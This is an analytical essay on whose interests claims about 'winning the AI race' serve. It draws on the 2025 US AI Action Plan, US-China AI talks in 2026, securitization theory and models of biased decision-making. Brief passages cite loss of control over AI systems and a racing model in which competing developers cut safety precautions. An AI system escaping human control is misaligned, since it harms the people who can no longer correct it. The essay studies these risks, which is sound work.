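# Whose interests talk of winning the AI race represents

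## What is meant by winning the AI race

The "AI race" is the common name for the competition between countries, chiefly the United States and China, to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2025 the Trump White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, usually known by its subtitle. The introduction begins with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial ...". Three officials signed the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. The plan lists more than ninety federal actions, according to *Beyond the Space Race*, an essay by Max Scott for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

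The officials open with a race claim, which is a statement that a country or group of countries must win, or must not lose, a competition in AI. Company executives, legislators and columnists also make race claims, and usually ask for something as well, such as a faster permit, an export ban or the repeal of a rule.

### The parts of a race claim

A complete race claim has six parts. The plan's opening sentence gives only two, a runner and a prize, and the reader has to find the other four in the pages that follow.

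| Part | Question | Answer in the 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Runner | Who is racing? | "The United States"; two sentences later, "the United States and its allies" |
| Rival | Against whom? | "Our competitors" in the introduction; China by name in later chapters |
| Prize | What does the winner get? | Global dominance, the power to set AI standards, economic and military benefits |
| Finish line | When has someone won? | None; the nearest thing to a test is having "the largest AI ecosystem" |
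| Cost of losing | What happens otherwise? | Other countries buy from rivals, and allies come to depend on an adversary's technology |
| Measure demanded | What must the government do? | Cut regulation, speed up data center permits, export American AI, keep advanced chips from adversaries |

The competitor in the race changes over the course of the plan. In the introduction, it is the nation. A page or two later, the White House writes that to keep the lead "America's private sector must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape", and from there on companies do most of the competing while the government removes obstacles. The "we" of a race claim is an implied collective actor, a group spoken of as one competitor with one interest, whether or not its members share it. In this plan, "we" covers chip designers, electricians, schoolchildren and the armed forces, and using the word assumes that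 they all want the same thing from AI.

The plan is weakest on what would count as winning. Trump's foreword calls on the country to "achieve and maintain" technological dominance, the introduction speaks of retaining it, and a later chapter describes America as already the world leader in data center construction, computing hardware and models. By the plan's own account, then, the United States is pursuing a position it already holds. The officials compare the contest to the space race, but Scott points out that the space race had visible milestones, such as reaching orbit and landing on the Moon, while AI development has no definite endpoint. *The Myth of the AI Race*, in Foreign Affairs, similarly objects that Washington treats AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". As a result, nobody can tell from the plan when the country would have won and could reconsider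 what it did for the sake of winning.

The link between the race and the measures also varies from chapter to chapter. It is direct for electricity, because AI needs power and American generating capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has built out its grid. The recommendation that a federal standards agency remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk rests on an argument about free speech, and its link to the race is much harder to find. Reporters at Axios (2025) read the whole document as a green light for industry in the name of global competition. That reading is fair for the deregulatory chapters, but it leaves out the money for research into how AI models work internally and how to control them, the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and the retraining of workers. A race claim can support safety measures as well as the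 removal of safety rules, depending on who chooses the measures.

### Four things winning has meant

The plan doesn't define what would count as winning, so readers have supplied their own definitions. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the American security analysts Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count at least five contests with China. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), a commentary on middle-sized powers, sorts the possible victories into military, economic and a hybrid of the two, in which a great power trades access to its AI for alliances. It adds that factions in Washington were still fighting over the choice from one decision to the next. Four meanings of winning come up often, and each kind of victory would enrich or protect a different group of Americans.

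**Reaching AGI first.** Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. Kahl and Mitre judged that American developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had a narrow lead, partly because of export controls, the government's limits on selling advanced chips abroad. They called the lead fragile and said the best Chinese models were only months behind. If this is what winning means, the direct winners are a handful of companies, their shareholders and the firms that supply them with computing power. Everyone else wins only if the companies' lead brings them benefits such as better medicine or protection from attack. It would also be hard to judge who had won because, as Scott notes, researchers have no agreed definition of AGI.

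Winning the AI race can mean having the world run on American technology. Sacks, quoted by Kahl and Mitre, said that 80 percent of the world using the American "tech stack" would be winning, and 80 percent using Chinese technology would be losing. The stack is the chips, data centers, models and standards that AI services run on. The winners in this sense are exporters, including chip designers, cloud providers and developers who sell models overseas. Every foreign sale counts as progress, whereas under the AGI meaning, selling a powerful chip to a Chinese laboratory counts as a setback. An American chip company and an American AI developer can therefore ask for opposite rules, each in the name of an American victory.

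**Military advantage.** Kahl and Mitre describe a contest to turn AI into better intelligence, faster decisions and autonomous weapons systems. They think Washington is badly placed for it, because its security agencies lack early access to the newest models and buy slowly, while Beijing obliges civilian firms to work with its military. The armed forces and their contractors would gain money and standing from winning. Ordinary residents would also benefit, whether or not they own shares, if the advantage deterred a war. People who rely on openness would lose out. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that a government that expects AI to be a decisive weapon has reason to lock the best models away. The Action Plan, by contrast, encourages open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, partly because startups and academics depend on them.

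**Economic growth.** On this view, the winner is the country that uses AI most widely, even if another country builds the best model. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* argues that the largest long-term benefits will go to countries that bridge the gap between invention and adoption, and it recommends spending on AI literacy, schools and small businesses. Employers who adopt AI well would gain, as would their customers and workers whose skills it complements. Workers who lose their jobs to AI would be worse off, even if their country's output rose. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio promise that AI will complement Americans' work and not replace it, but the plan also directs money to rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI.

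These victories support one another in much of what the plan contains, such as a bigger grid and more trained electricians, but they conflict in particular decisions. The plan's logic is roughly that foreign sales pay for research, research produces better models, and the military and the wider economy both use them. The conflict arises because advanced AI can bring most of its benefits by spreading through an economy and to allies, and the AI Frontiers commentary observes that this spread is at odds with strict security. An official deciding whether to license a chip for export, or whether to let a developer publish a model's weights, has to choose which victory comes first, and therefore which Americans' interests to favor.

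### From China's 2017 plan to the talks of 2026

In July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, published a national plan to make the country the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. American advocates of a faster pace have cited that date ever since. Congress created the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired. Its final report, in 2021, set a 2025 deadline for the armed forces and intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" and named their shortage of AI talent among the greatest obstacles. Just Security later judged that neither would meet the deadline. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Trump signed an order on American AI leadership within days of returning to office in January 2025, which led to the Action Plan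 that July.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, the two sides set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists this seventh of eight items in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the leaders also agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. Ben Berkowitz, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), noted that neither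 government had made clear what sort of incident would justify using the channel, and that Trump had called beating China the main thing that matters in the race.

When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither side had explained how this would work. Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition, but in the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous"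 Chinese models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centers abroad.

Who is ahead in late 2026 depends on what counts as winning. American companies make the strongest publicly available models, with the best Chinese ones some months behind, and Chinese companies lead among open-weight models. On chips, Bessent told his interviewer that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license, that China had ordered few of them, and that Chinese chipmakers were "probably many years behind". He was defending his own government's policy, and his estimate is a guess. Other measures favor China. Kahl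 and Mitre say it leads the world in installing industrial robots, and Asia Times (2026) reports that it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July. Those partnerships matter a great deal under Sacks's test but very little in a race to AGI.

### Truth, sincerity and benefit

A claim about the AI race raises three separate questions: whether it is true, whether the speaker believes it, and who gains if others accept it. People who argue about the race often treat an answer to one as an answer to all three.

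A claim can be true and still serve the person making it. The Hill found in 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected endorsements from businesses, including one from Arm, which welcomed faster construction of data centers and the export of American AI. Arm, a British company owned mostly by Japan's SoftBank, designs chips that go into data centers. Even if the observers were right, Arm's gain shows that the beneficiaries, meaning those who gain money, power, safety or status if the government adopts a measure, need not be the same people as the "we" in whose name the government adopts it.

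A claim can also be sincere and mistaken. An official may believe that the first country to reach AGI takes everything and may ask for sacrifices on that basis. If Kahl and Mitre are right that the first mover's advantage may not be decisive, because others soon obtain comparable models, those sacrifices achieve less than the official expects. And a self-interested claim can benefit the public. AI companies want more electricity for their own reasons, but a larger and more reliable grid would help households too, provided households do not end up paying the companies' share of it.

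The same questions apply to those who reject talk of a race. China's government presents the country's open models as inclusive and cooperative, and Scott, who himself criticizes the race idea, observes that they also help China shape technical standards and rely less on American technology. Because China trails in chips, its government has an obvious interest in persuading others that nobody should be racing.

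Asking whose interests a race claim represents therefore means asking whom its "we" includes, who would gain from the measure that comes with it, and who would bear its burdens, which may include risk. Kahl and Mitre's fifth contest is a race to the bottom, in which both sides are tempted to cut corners on safety and so make misuse, accidental military escalation or loss of control over an AI system more likely. People in countries that are in no position to win would bear those risks too.

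## Securitization theory and the collective actor in race claims

The three officials who signed the introduction to the Action Plan wrote in the name of more than 330 million people. Securitization theory, from international relations, describes statements of this kind, in which someone names a danger to a group and asks for unusual measures to meet it. The theory is useful for judging race claims because it separates the speaker from what the speaker wants to protect, so a reader can ask about each.

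### The five elements

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Buzan and Wæver belonged to the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, and other scholars call their approach the Copenhagen School. Earlier work on security mostly asked which dangers a state faced, and by the 1990s many researchers wanted to include poverty, human rights and the environment. The Copenhagen School asked how an issue comes to be treated as a security issue. In the book's short definition, quoted in E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*, security issues are "staged as existential threats to a referent object by a securitizing actor", who thereby wins support for emergency measures.

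The definition has five elements:

- The **securitizing actor** is whoever presents the issue as a threat to survival, usually a minister, a general or someone else in authority.
- The **referent object** is the thing said to be in danger, such as a state, a nation, an industry or a species.
- The **existential threat** is the danger itself. Wæver's test, in Wæver, in *Securitization and Desecuritization*, is whether it could "alter the premises for all other questions", as a conquest would.
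- The **audience** is the people whose acceptance the actor needs. Until they accept, the actor has made only a securitizing move.
- The **exceptional measures** are the steps that normal rules would forbid or slow down, such as secrecy, special powers or the use of force.

The Copenhagen School took from the philosopher J. L. Austin the idea that saying something can be a way of doing it. A person who says "I promise" makes a promise, and a head of government who calls something a threat to national survival claims a right to act outside the usual rules. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) compares terrorism with road accidents, which kill many more people each year. Governments have treated road deaths as a routine matter, but after September 2001 they cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

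The actor and the referent object are separate roles because a demand for special powers needs a better justification than the speaker's wish for them. A general who said his career was in danger would get no emergency budget, but he might get one by saying the country was in danger, since most people accept that a country has a right to survive. The country cannot confirm or deny what he says, because it speaks only through people who claim to represent it. Wæver writes that society "never speaks, it is only there to be spoken for".

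In practice the roles can overlap almost completely. During the Cold War, the communist governments of Eastern Europe, speaking for the state, treated much contact with the West as a threat to order. Wæver argues that by order they meant the survival of the system and of the people who ran it. The claim stopped working in 1989, largely because the elites had lost confidence in it.

None of the five elements is a beneficiary. The nearest role in the 1998 book is the functional actor, which strongly affects a security issue, and may gain or lose from it, without declaring the threat or being the thing in danger. A polluting factory in an argument over the environment is an example. Wæver leaves the question of gain aside because, in his view, every attempt to define a people's objective interests has failed. He grants that elites often present their own interests as "national security", but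 he rejects the usual reply that the people's real interests lie elsewhere and the critic knows what they are. A reader can therefore use the theory to work out who is speaking for whom, but has to look at money, votes and policy to find out who gains.

### The Scale AI advertisement

On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Wang, who had attended the inauguration, was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares the labeled data that companies use to train AI models. A QR code in the advertisement led to a letter with a five-point plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

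Wang is the securitizing actor, though an unusual one, because he held no public office and had to buy the space. In the letter, which Scale AI put on its website, he bases his authority on the company's work for leading AI developers and the Department of Defense.

The referent object is harder to identify. The headline names America, but the letter says that America's "global leadership" in AI is at risk. Many countries have lost first place in an industry and survived. Wang relies on the word "war" and the warning that "we risk falling and staying behind" to make the loss of a lead sound like a threat to survival. "Staying" matters most, because a country that fell behind for good could not repair the damage later, which comes close to Wæver's test. His evidence is that Chinese models were more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were when he wrote the letter, and that China's government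 spends about ten times as much as Washington on putting AI to use.

Wang addressed the letter to Trump, but its audience also included readers of the Post and the leaders in Congress and the technology industry with whom he said he would share it. In April he made the same case to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, in *Statement by Alexandr Wang* (2025), and thanked its members for their bipartisan interest in American leadership. At a technology conference in Doha, Qatar, in February, most of the audience disagreed with him, according to TechCrunch's *Web Summit attendees aren't buying Scale AI CEO’s push for America* (2025). People there have less reason than a congressional committee to hope for an American victory.

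The example fits the theory worst on the fifth element. Wang asked the government to spend more on AI and shift the money toward computing power and data, review regulations that affect the AI workforce, make every federal agency ready for AI by 2027, launch an energy plan within a hundred days, set up a task force, and develop standards for testing AI models. Presidents receive requests like these every year, and none of them requires suspending a law. Wang made them in the language of war, which can still help ordinary requests by giving them higher priority and making opponents look careless about the country's safety.

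The letter also shows how a company could benefit from race claims. Wang objects that the government puts roughly 90 percent of its AI investment into algorithms, while leading companies put about 60 percent into computing power, 30 percent into data and 10 percent into algorithms. He wants Washington to copy the companies. His company, Scale, sells data and already had defense contracts. It also had an interest in tests, and released one called Humanity's Last Exam that same week. The advice could still be right, since the head of a data company may know better than most people that the government is short of usable data.

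Wang uses "we" to mean Scale when he describes the company's help to the Pentagon, and the United States when he warns of falling behind. He meant Scale again when he told a television interviewer that week, "We took out a full page ad", according to GoTranscript. By the summer he had left Scale for Meta, which paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the company, according to Contrary Research.

### From "America" to "the West"

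Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, used a larger "we" in an essay the firm published in June 2023. He dismissed fears that AI would kill people, ruin society, destroy jobs or increase inequality. The greatest risk, he wrote, was that China would win global dominance in AI "and we – the United States and the West – do not".

The group Andreessen calls "we" changes size several times in the closing pages. He sets it against China, then defines it as the United States and the West, then urges that AI go into "our economy and society", which treats the West as a single economy and society. He wants to protect "our way of life", which is much closer to an existential claim than Wang's loss of leadership. Fortune (2023) quotes his call to drive "American and Western AI to absolute global dominance", followed by "We win, they lose". In the last paragraph,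 "we" means Andreessen and his firm, who are thrilled to back as many AI engineers as they can.

Widening the group from Americans to the West adds people to protect but removes the means of consulting them. Americans who object to a policy can vote, sue or call a senator, but the West has no electorate and no court. Its members also don't share the prize. If winning means that most of the world runs on American technology, which was David Sacks's test, then every sale by a French or Canadian developer counts against the United States, though by Andreessen's wording it is a Western success. A European company may therefore be part of the "we" when Andreessen describes the danger but not when Sacks measures success. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar move in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial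 Intelligence*, read the essay as presenting the free world as what needs protecting, with the United States standing in for it.

Andreessen argues that the gains would reach everyone, because the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to the largest possible market, so prices fall and customers end up with most of the value. That may be right, but it applies equally to a cheap Chinese model, so it gives customers no reason to care who wins. The case for preferring an American victory has to rest on the threat to "our way of life", and so on how China's government would use its lead.

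### Threat, risk and ordinary politics

People can call AI a security matter without asking for emergency powers. Mark Rhinard and colleagues (2024) distinguish three ways of treating a public problem, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells adapted the distinction to AI.

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| How speakers describe the issue | Something will directly harm what people value | Conditions exist that could lead to harm | The issue is one that government can measure and adjust |
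| What they ask for | Defense against an outside danger | Better management and greater resilience | The most useful balance with other goods |
| What acceptance permits | Exceptional measures, including secrecy and action without the usual limits | Precautions and margins of safety | Trade-offs |

Suppose a Chinese laboratory releases a model three months behind the best American one. An official who treats the news as a threat might classify American research and ban exports overnight. An official who treats it as a risk might check how much hospitals depend on a single supplier and require developers to protect their models from theft. An official who treats it as ordinary politics would ask whether another billion dollars would be better spent on AI research or on schools.

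Whether an issue is treated as ordinary politics or as a threat makes a large difference to the people who bear the burden. In ordinary politics, a town that doesn't want a data center can name its price or refuse. When the issue is treated as a threat, the town's objection sounds petty, because few people will bargain over the nation's survival. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells prefer the language of risk, which they think produces steadier policy and more cooperation, but they give little attention to one drawback. An emergency ends, while precautions against a risk that nobody can eliminate may continue indefinitely, along with the powers and budgets of the agencies that run them.

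Policies don't always match the language around them. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who coded 25 American texts, class President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI as mostly about risk. One of its rules required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. Drug and aircraft makers face similar duties, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that ordinary politics could have produced the rule. They contrast this with a 2024 recommendation from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of AGI. They think the public would also have to accept AI as a security threat before the government could register, monitor and control every model above a certain capability. Safety advocates who want such a system therefore have their own reason to talk of emergencies.

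### When humanity takes the nation's place

In macrosecuritization, the thing to protect is larger than a nation. The term comes from Buzan and Wæver's *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations* (2009). The Cold War is the standard case, because governments on both sides subordinated dozens of local conflicts to one worldwide struggle. Andreessen's West is larger than a nation but smaller than humanity. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, addressed a threat to all of humanity in a one-sentence statement that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

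When humanity is the referent object, China's people are among those in danger, and the threat is AI itself or its misuse. People who accept this claim will want an agreement with China and may want to slow down, whereas people who accept that China endangers the nation will want to deny it chips and develop AI faster. Both groups ask for sacrifices for the sake of survival.

Security claims made on behalf of humanity have been less effective than those made on behalf of states. Buzan and Wæver explain that states and similar groups easily cast one another as threats, while claims on behalf of anything larger have trouble finding an audience. People know who "we" are partly by knowing who "they" are, and humanity has no other group to define itself against. It also has no government that could accept the claim and act on it. Sears (2023), cited by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, attributes most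 past failures to protect humanity as a whole to great powers putting their own security first.

Measures that protect one country can still protect the rest of the world. If Washington makes companies screen orders for synthetic DNA because it fears an attack on Americans, everyone else becomes safer too. If it makes developers guard their models against Chinese spies, the models also become harder for terrorists to steal. The United States gave up its biological weapons partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and an international ban followed. National and global protection conflict over speed and military use. In the extreme case that Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe, a government that expects its rival to gain an unbeatable AI system might bomb the rival's data centers first. One official can appeal to both kinds of protection, as Scott Bessent did in his interview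 after the Shenzhen summit.

People who speak for humanity need the same scrutiny as people who speak for America. Nobody elected the signatories of the 2023 statement to represent humanity. Some of them run companies that could afford strict licensing more easily than a startup could, and some run research groups that depend on donors who worry about extinction. As with Wang, these interests suggest who might gain from the warning but don't settle whether it is correct.

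### Whether a nation has one interest

In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952), the political scientist Arnold Wolfers warned that the phrase "national security" might mean different things to different people, or nothing precise at all, and that it let them put an attractive label on whatever policy they favored. He still thought security was real, and defined it as the absence of threats to values a nation already has and, in a subjective sense, the absence of fear that those values will be attacked. On that definition, a nation can have more or less security, and gaining more means giving up other things people value. A citizen who hears that AI leadership is vital to national security can ask which values it protects, and how much of the others people would have to give up for it.

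Even if citizens answer carefully, their answers may not combine into a national preference. Three voters, for example, might choose among three policies. Under "Faster," the country drops rules and builds at full speed. Under "Safer," it tests its own models strictly, whatever China does. Under "Cooperate," both countries accept limits.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
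| Electrician who wires data centers | Faster | Safer | Cooperate |
| Hospital safety officer | Safer | Cooperate | Faster |
| Farmer who exports soybeans to China | Cooperate | Faster | Safer |

The electrician wants the work and distrusts any deal with Beijing. The safety officer fears accidents most. The farmer wants calm relations with China or, failing that, rapid growth, and sees no point in strict tests if China gives nothing in return.

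When the three voters choose between the policies in pairs, each vote splits two to one. The electrician and the farmer prefer faster to safer, the electrician and the safety officer prefer safer to cooperate, and the safety officer and the farmer prefer cooperate to faster. The majority's preferences therefore run in a circle, although each voter's are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

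Because the group has no overall preference, the order of voting decides the result. If the first vote is between "safer" and "cooperate", "safer" wins and then loses to "faster". If the first vote is between "faster" and "cooperate", the final winner is "safer", and if it is between "faster" and "safer", the final winner is "cooperate". An official who wants speed can therefore get it by settling the question of cooperation first and then asking the country to choose between "faster" and "safer". Many race claims start from that second choice, with an agreement already ruled out.

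Cycles are unusual. If three voters each pick at random among the six possible rankings, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle, or about 6 percent. A cycle cannot appear if everyone places the policies on a single line from caution to speed and prefers those nearest to a favorite point. The farmer breaks that pattern by preferring both ends to the middle. The example shows that a national preference may not exist, so anyone who claims there is one should offer some evidence.

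Groups can nevertheless act as one under the right conditions. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit count something as an agent if it forms beliefs about the world, has goals, and acts on its beliefs to reach its goals. A group qualifies if its organization keeps those beliefs and goals consistent, which majority voting alone can't guarantee.

| | Is China about to overtake? | If so, should the test go? | Drop the test? |
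|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official's answers are consistent, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two reasons and accepting what follows from them. It would then drop the test, although two of its three members want to keep it.

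By List and Pettit's standard, the US government is an agent because its courts, budgets and procedures keep its decisions reasonably consistent. Scale AI is an agent too, but the West isn't, and neither are the American people apart from their institutions. "America must win" makes sense when "America" means the government, which can decide to try. Inferring from this what Americans want is doubtful, because the officials' table shows that a well-organized group can adopt a course that most of its members reject.

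### Objections, and the interest that citizens share

Securitization theory has had critics from the start, and several of their complaints bear on race claims. One is that the theory cannot establish whether a threat is real. Wæver deliberately defines a security problem as whatever elites declare to be one, so his theory does not distinguish a sound warning from a false alarm. Calling a threat "constructed" therefore does not mean that it was invented. Wang was right that the gap with China had narrowed, but by late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind, so the overtaking he feared had not happened. Only evidence about models, chips and budgets can settle such points. The omission also matters because some threats may deserve emergency treatment, as critics cited by Critical Legal Thinking think climate change does.

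The theory is also vague about the audience. McDonald (2008), in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, complains that its founders never explain how anyone would know that an audience had accepted a claim, or what follows if it refuses. His example is Tony Blair's case for invading Iraq in 2003. The theory's own texts allow that Blair might have succeeded when he described Saddam Hussein's weapons as a danger, when Parliament voted for war, or when the troops went in. Wang's letter raises the same difficulty. If Trump was the audience that counted, his agreement was enough and the people who disagreed in Qatar were irrelevant, but if the public has to consent, a president's approval proves little. Some of Wang's requests have counterparts in the Action Plan of July 2025, but the administration already favored building more power plants, so it's hard to say that he persuaded anyone.

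McDonald adds that issues can become security matters gradually, without a decisive speech. Australia's government sent its navy to stop a ship carrying rescued asylum seekers in 2001, but politicians had been describing asylum seekers as a danger since the mid-1990s and had already built detention centers for them. The AI race has a similar history. China's 2017 plan, the 2021 commission report and the 2022 chip restrictions each made the next race claim easier to accept. McDonald also objects that the theory focuses mostly on powerful speakers, and this makes it less useful for identifying burdens, which often fall on people who were not consulted.

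The most serious objection to the suspicion that race claims are merely a cover for private gain is that citizens can share a real interest in not being dominated by a rival state. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defines a person as dominated when someone else has the power to interfere with them at will, even if that power is never used. A foreign government able to shut down a country's power grid, or the AI systems that its hospitals rely on, would have that kind of power over rich and poor alike. Protection against it is a public good, so if one citizen has it, all do. Wæver's doubt about objective interests looks too sweeping here, because one can be unsure what is best for a people and still be fairly sure that subjection is bad for nearly all of them.

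Suppose "domination by China" joins the voters' list as a fourth outcome, and all three rank it last. They now have a unanimous preference, so the national interest exists. But the cycle among faster, safer and cooperate remains, because agreeing to avoid domination doesn't settle how to avoid it. A race claim adds a prediction about how, usually that the alternatives to speed end in defeat.

How persuasive the prediction needs to be depends on the values and probabilities involved. If the safety officer values a successful agreement with China at 6, going faster at 4 and domination at 0, she will abandon the agreement if she thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of ending in domination, since 6 × 2/3 = 4. Going faster then beats both other options by two votes to one, and the circle disappears. If she also believes that going faster has a one-in-four chance of ending just as badly,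 through war or an accident, its value to her drops to 3, and she will abandon the agreement only if she thinks its chance of failure is above one half. The shared interest can therefore justify a race, provided that someone has estimated the dangers of both racing and the agreement, but many race claims give only the danger of losing.

People everywhere have an interest in escaping domination, whether by a foreign government or by institutions in their own country. An American agency with secret powers, or a company whose AI systems the whole economy depends on, could also dominate Americans. Kenyans, Indonesians and Chinese citizens have the same reason to fear domination, and the Action Plan's goal of "global dominance" gives them little comfort. In what political scientists call a security dilemma, one state arms to protect itself, and others, unable to tell whether it is preparing to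 defend or attack, arm in response until everyone is less safe. A Chinese official who reads that America must dominate AI can truthfully tell a Chinese audience that a rival state wants to be able to dominate them.

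## How the size and division of the prize change the risk people accept

People who agree that they don't want to live under a foreign power can still disagree about how much danger to accept to avoid it. They may expect different things from AI, but they also stand to gain different shares of the prize and suffer different shares of the damage if rushing goes wrong. Simple arithmetic shows how much a country and one of its own companies can disagree for this reason.

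### A bad gamble for the country and a good one for a company

Suppose a government is thinking of dropping a safety test so that its AI developers can go faster. Speed would raise the country's chance of winning by Δp and the chance of a disaster by Δd. Winning is worth V to the whole country, and the disaster would cost it L. The country gains from going faster if

Δp × V > Δd × L.

A decision-maker who would receive a share s of the prize and bear a share t of the loss gains if

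s × Δp × V > t × Δd × L.

Suppose speed adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning a $100 billion prize and 5 points to the chance of a disaster costing $1,000 billion, such as criminals using a stolen model to shut down the banks. One company would collect 10 percent of the prize and bear 1 percent of the loss.

| | Share of prize | Share of loss | Expected gain ($bn) | Expected loss ($bn) | Net ($bn) |
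|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country | 100% | 100% | 20 | 50 | −30 |
| The company | 10% | 1% | 2 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
| Everyone else in the country | 90% | 99% | 18 | 49.5 | −31.5 |

The country should refuse and the company should accept, even though they agree about the prize, the disaster and both probabilities. They can want opposite things without either one lying or being mistaken.

The company's bias ratio is its share of the gains divided by its share of the losses, which here is 0.10 / 0.01 = 10. The country's expected loss from this gamble is 2.5 times its expected gain, so anyone with a bias ratio above 2.5 will accept it. The added risk that a decision-maker will tolerate also rises in proportion to the ratio. Going faster stops being worthwhile for the country once it adds more than 2 percentage points to the chance of disaster, while the limit for the company is 20. Another $1,000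 billion of damage abroad from the same disaster would change neither calculation, because neither the company nor its government answers to the people who would bear that loss.

The company's share of the prize depends on what winning brings. Revenue from sales goes mostly to the sellers, while safety from attack benefits everyone about equally. Suppose winning also brought $200 billion worth of security, and the company received 1 percent of it. The country's expected gain would rise to $60 billion, so the country should now accept the risk. The company's share of the larger prize would fall to 4 percent, and its bias ratio to 4. Describing a commercial prize as a security prize therefore makes the company's interest look closer to the country's than it is. If winning would in fact bring security, though, the company and the country may want the same thing.

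The bias ratio comes from Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* (2007), which asks why governments fight when fighting destroys wealth they could have divided. They measured a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the spoils divided by their share of the country's wealth, which a war puts at risk. Bias can also come from gains other than money, such as more power for a general or an easier reelection for a wartime president. A leader who expects to lose office after a defeat has a bias below 1 and is more cautious than the citizens.

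In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, two countries have wealth of 100 each and even odds of winning a war. War costs each side a tenth of its wealth, and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's. On average, a country gains 20 and loses 30 by fighting, so a leader attacks only with a bias above 1.5. Jackson and Morelli prove that two unbiased leaders never go to war if they can pay each other and keep their promises. Since war destroys wealth, there is always some payment that both prefer to fighting. If one leader in the example has a bias of 3 and the other has none, the unbiased leader pays 10 and there is no war. If both have a bias of 3, no payment can prevent the war, even though both know the odds exactly.

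Citizens can do better with a biased leader, because the payment of 10 goes to the country whose leader looked ready to fight. An American president who seems too eager to race might win concessions from Beijing, but Chinese citizens could reason the same way about their own leader, and two such leaders end up at war. When nobody can enforce a treaty, even unbiased leaders may fight, partly because a payment strengthens whoever receives it. In another example, a payment of 10 improves the recipient's odds so much that it attacks anyway, while a payment of 8 keeps the peace. An AI bargain in which one side handed over chips or models would have the same problem.

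### How enmity lowers safety

The share model treats the danger as fixed, but rivals can increase it by reacting to one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calculated how much it grows in a simple model where several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

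Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

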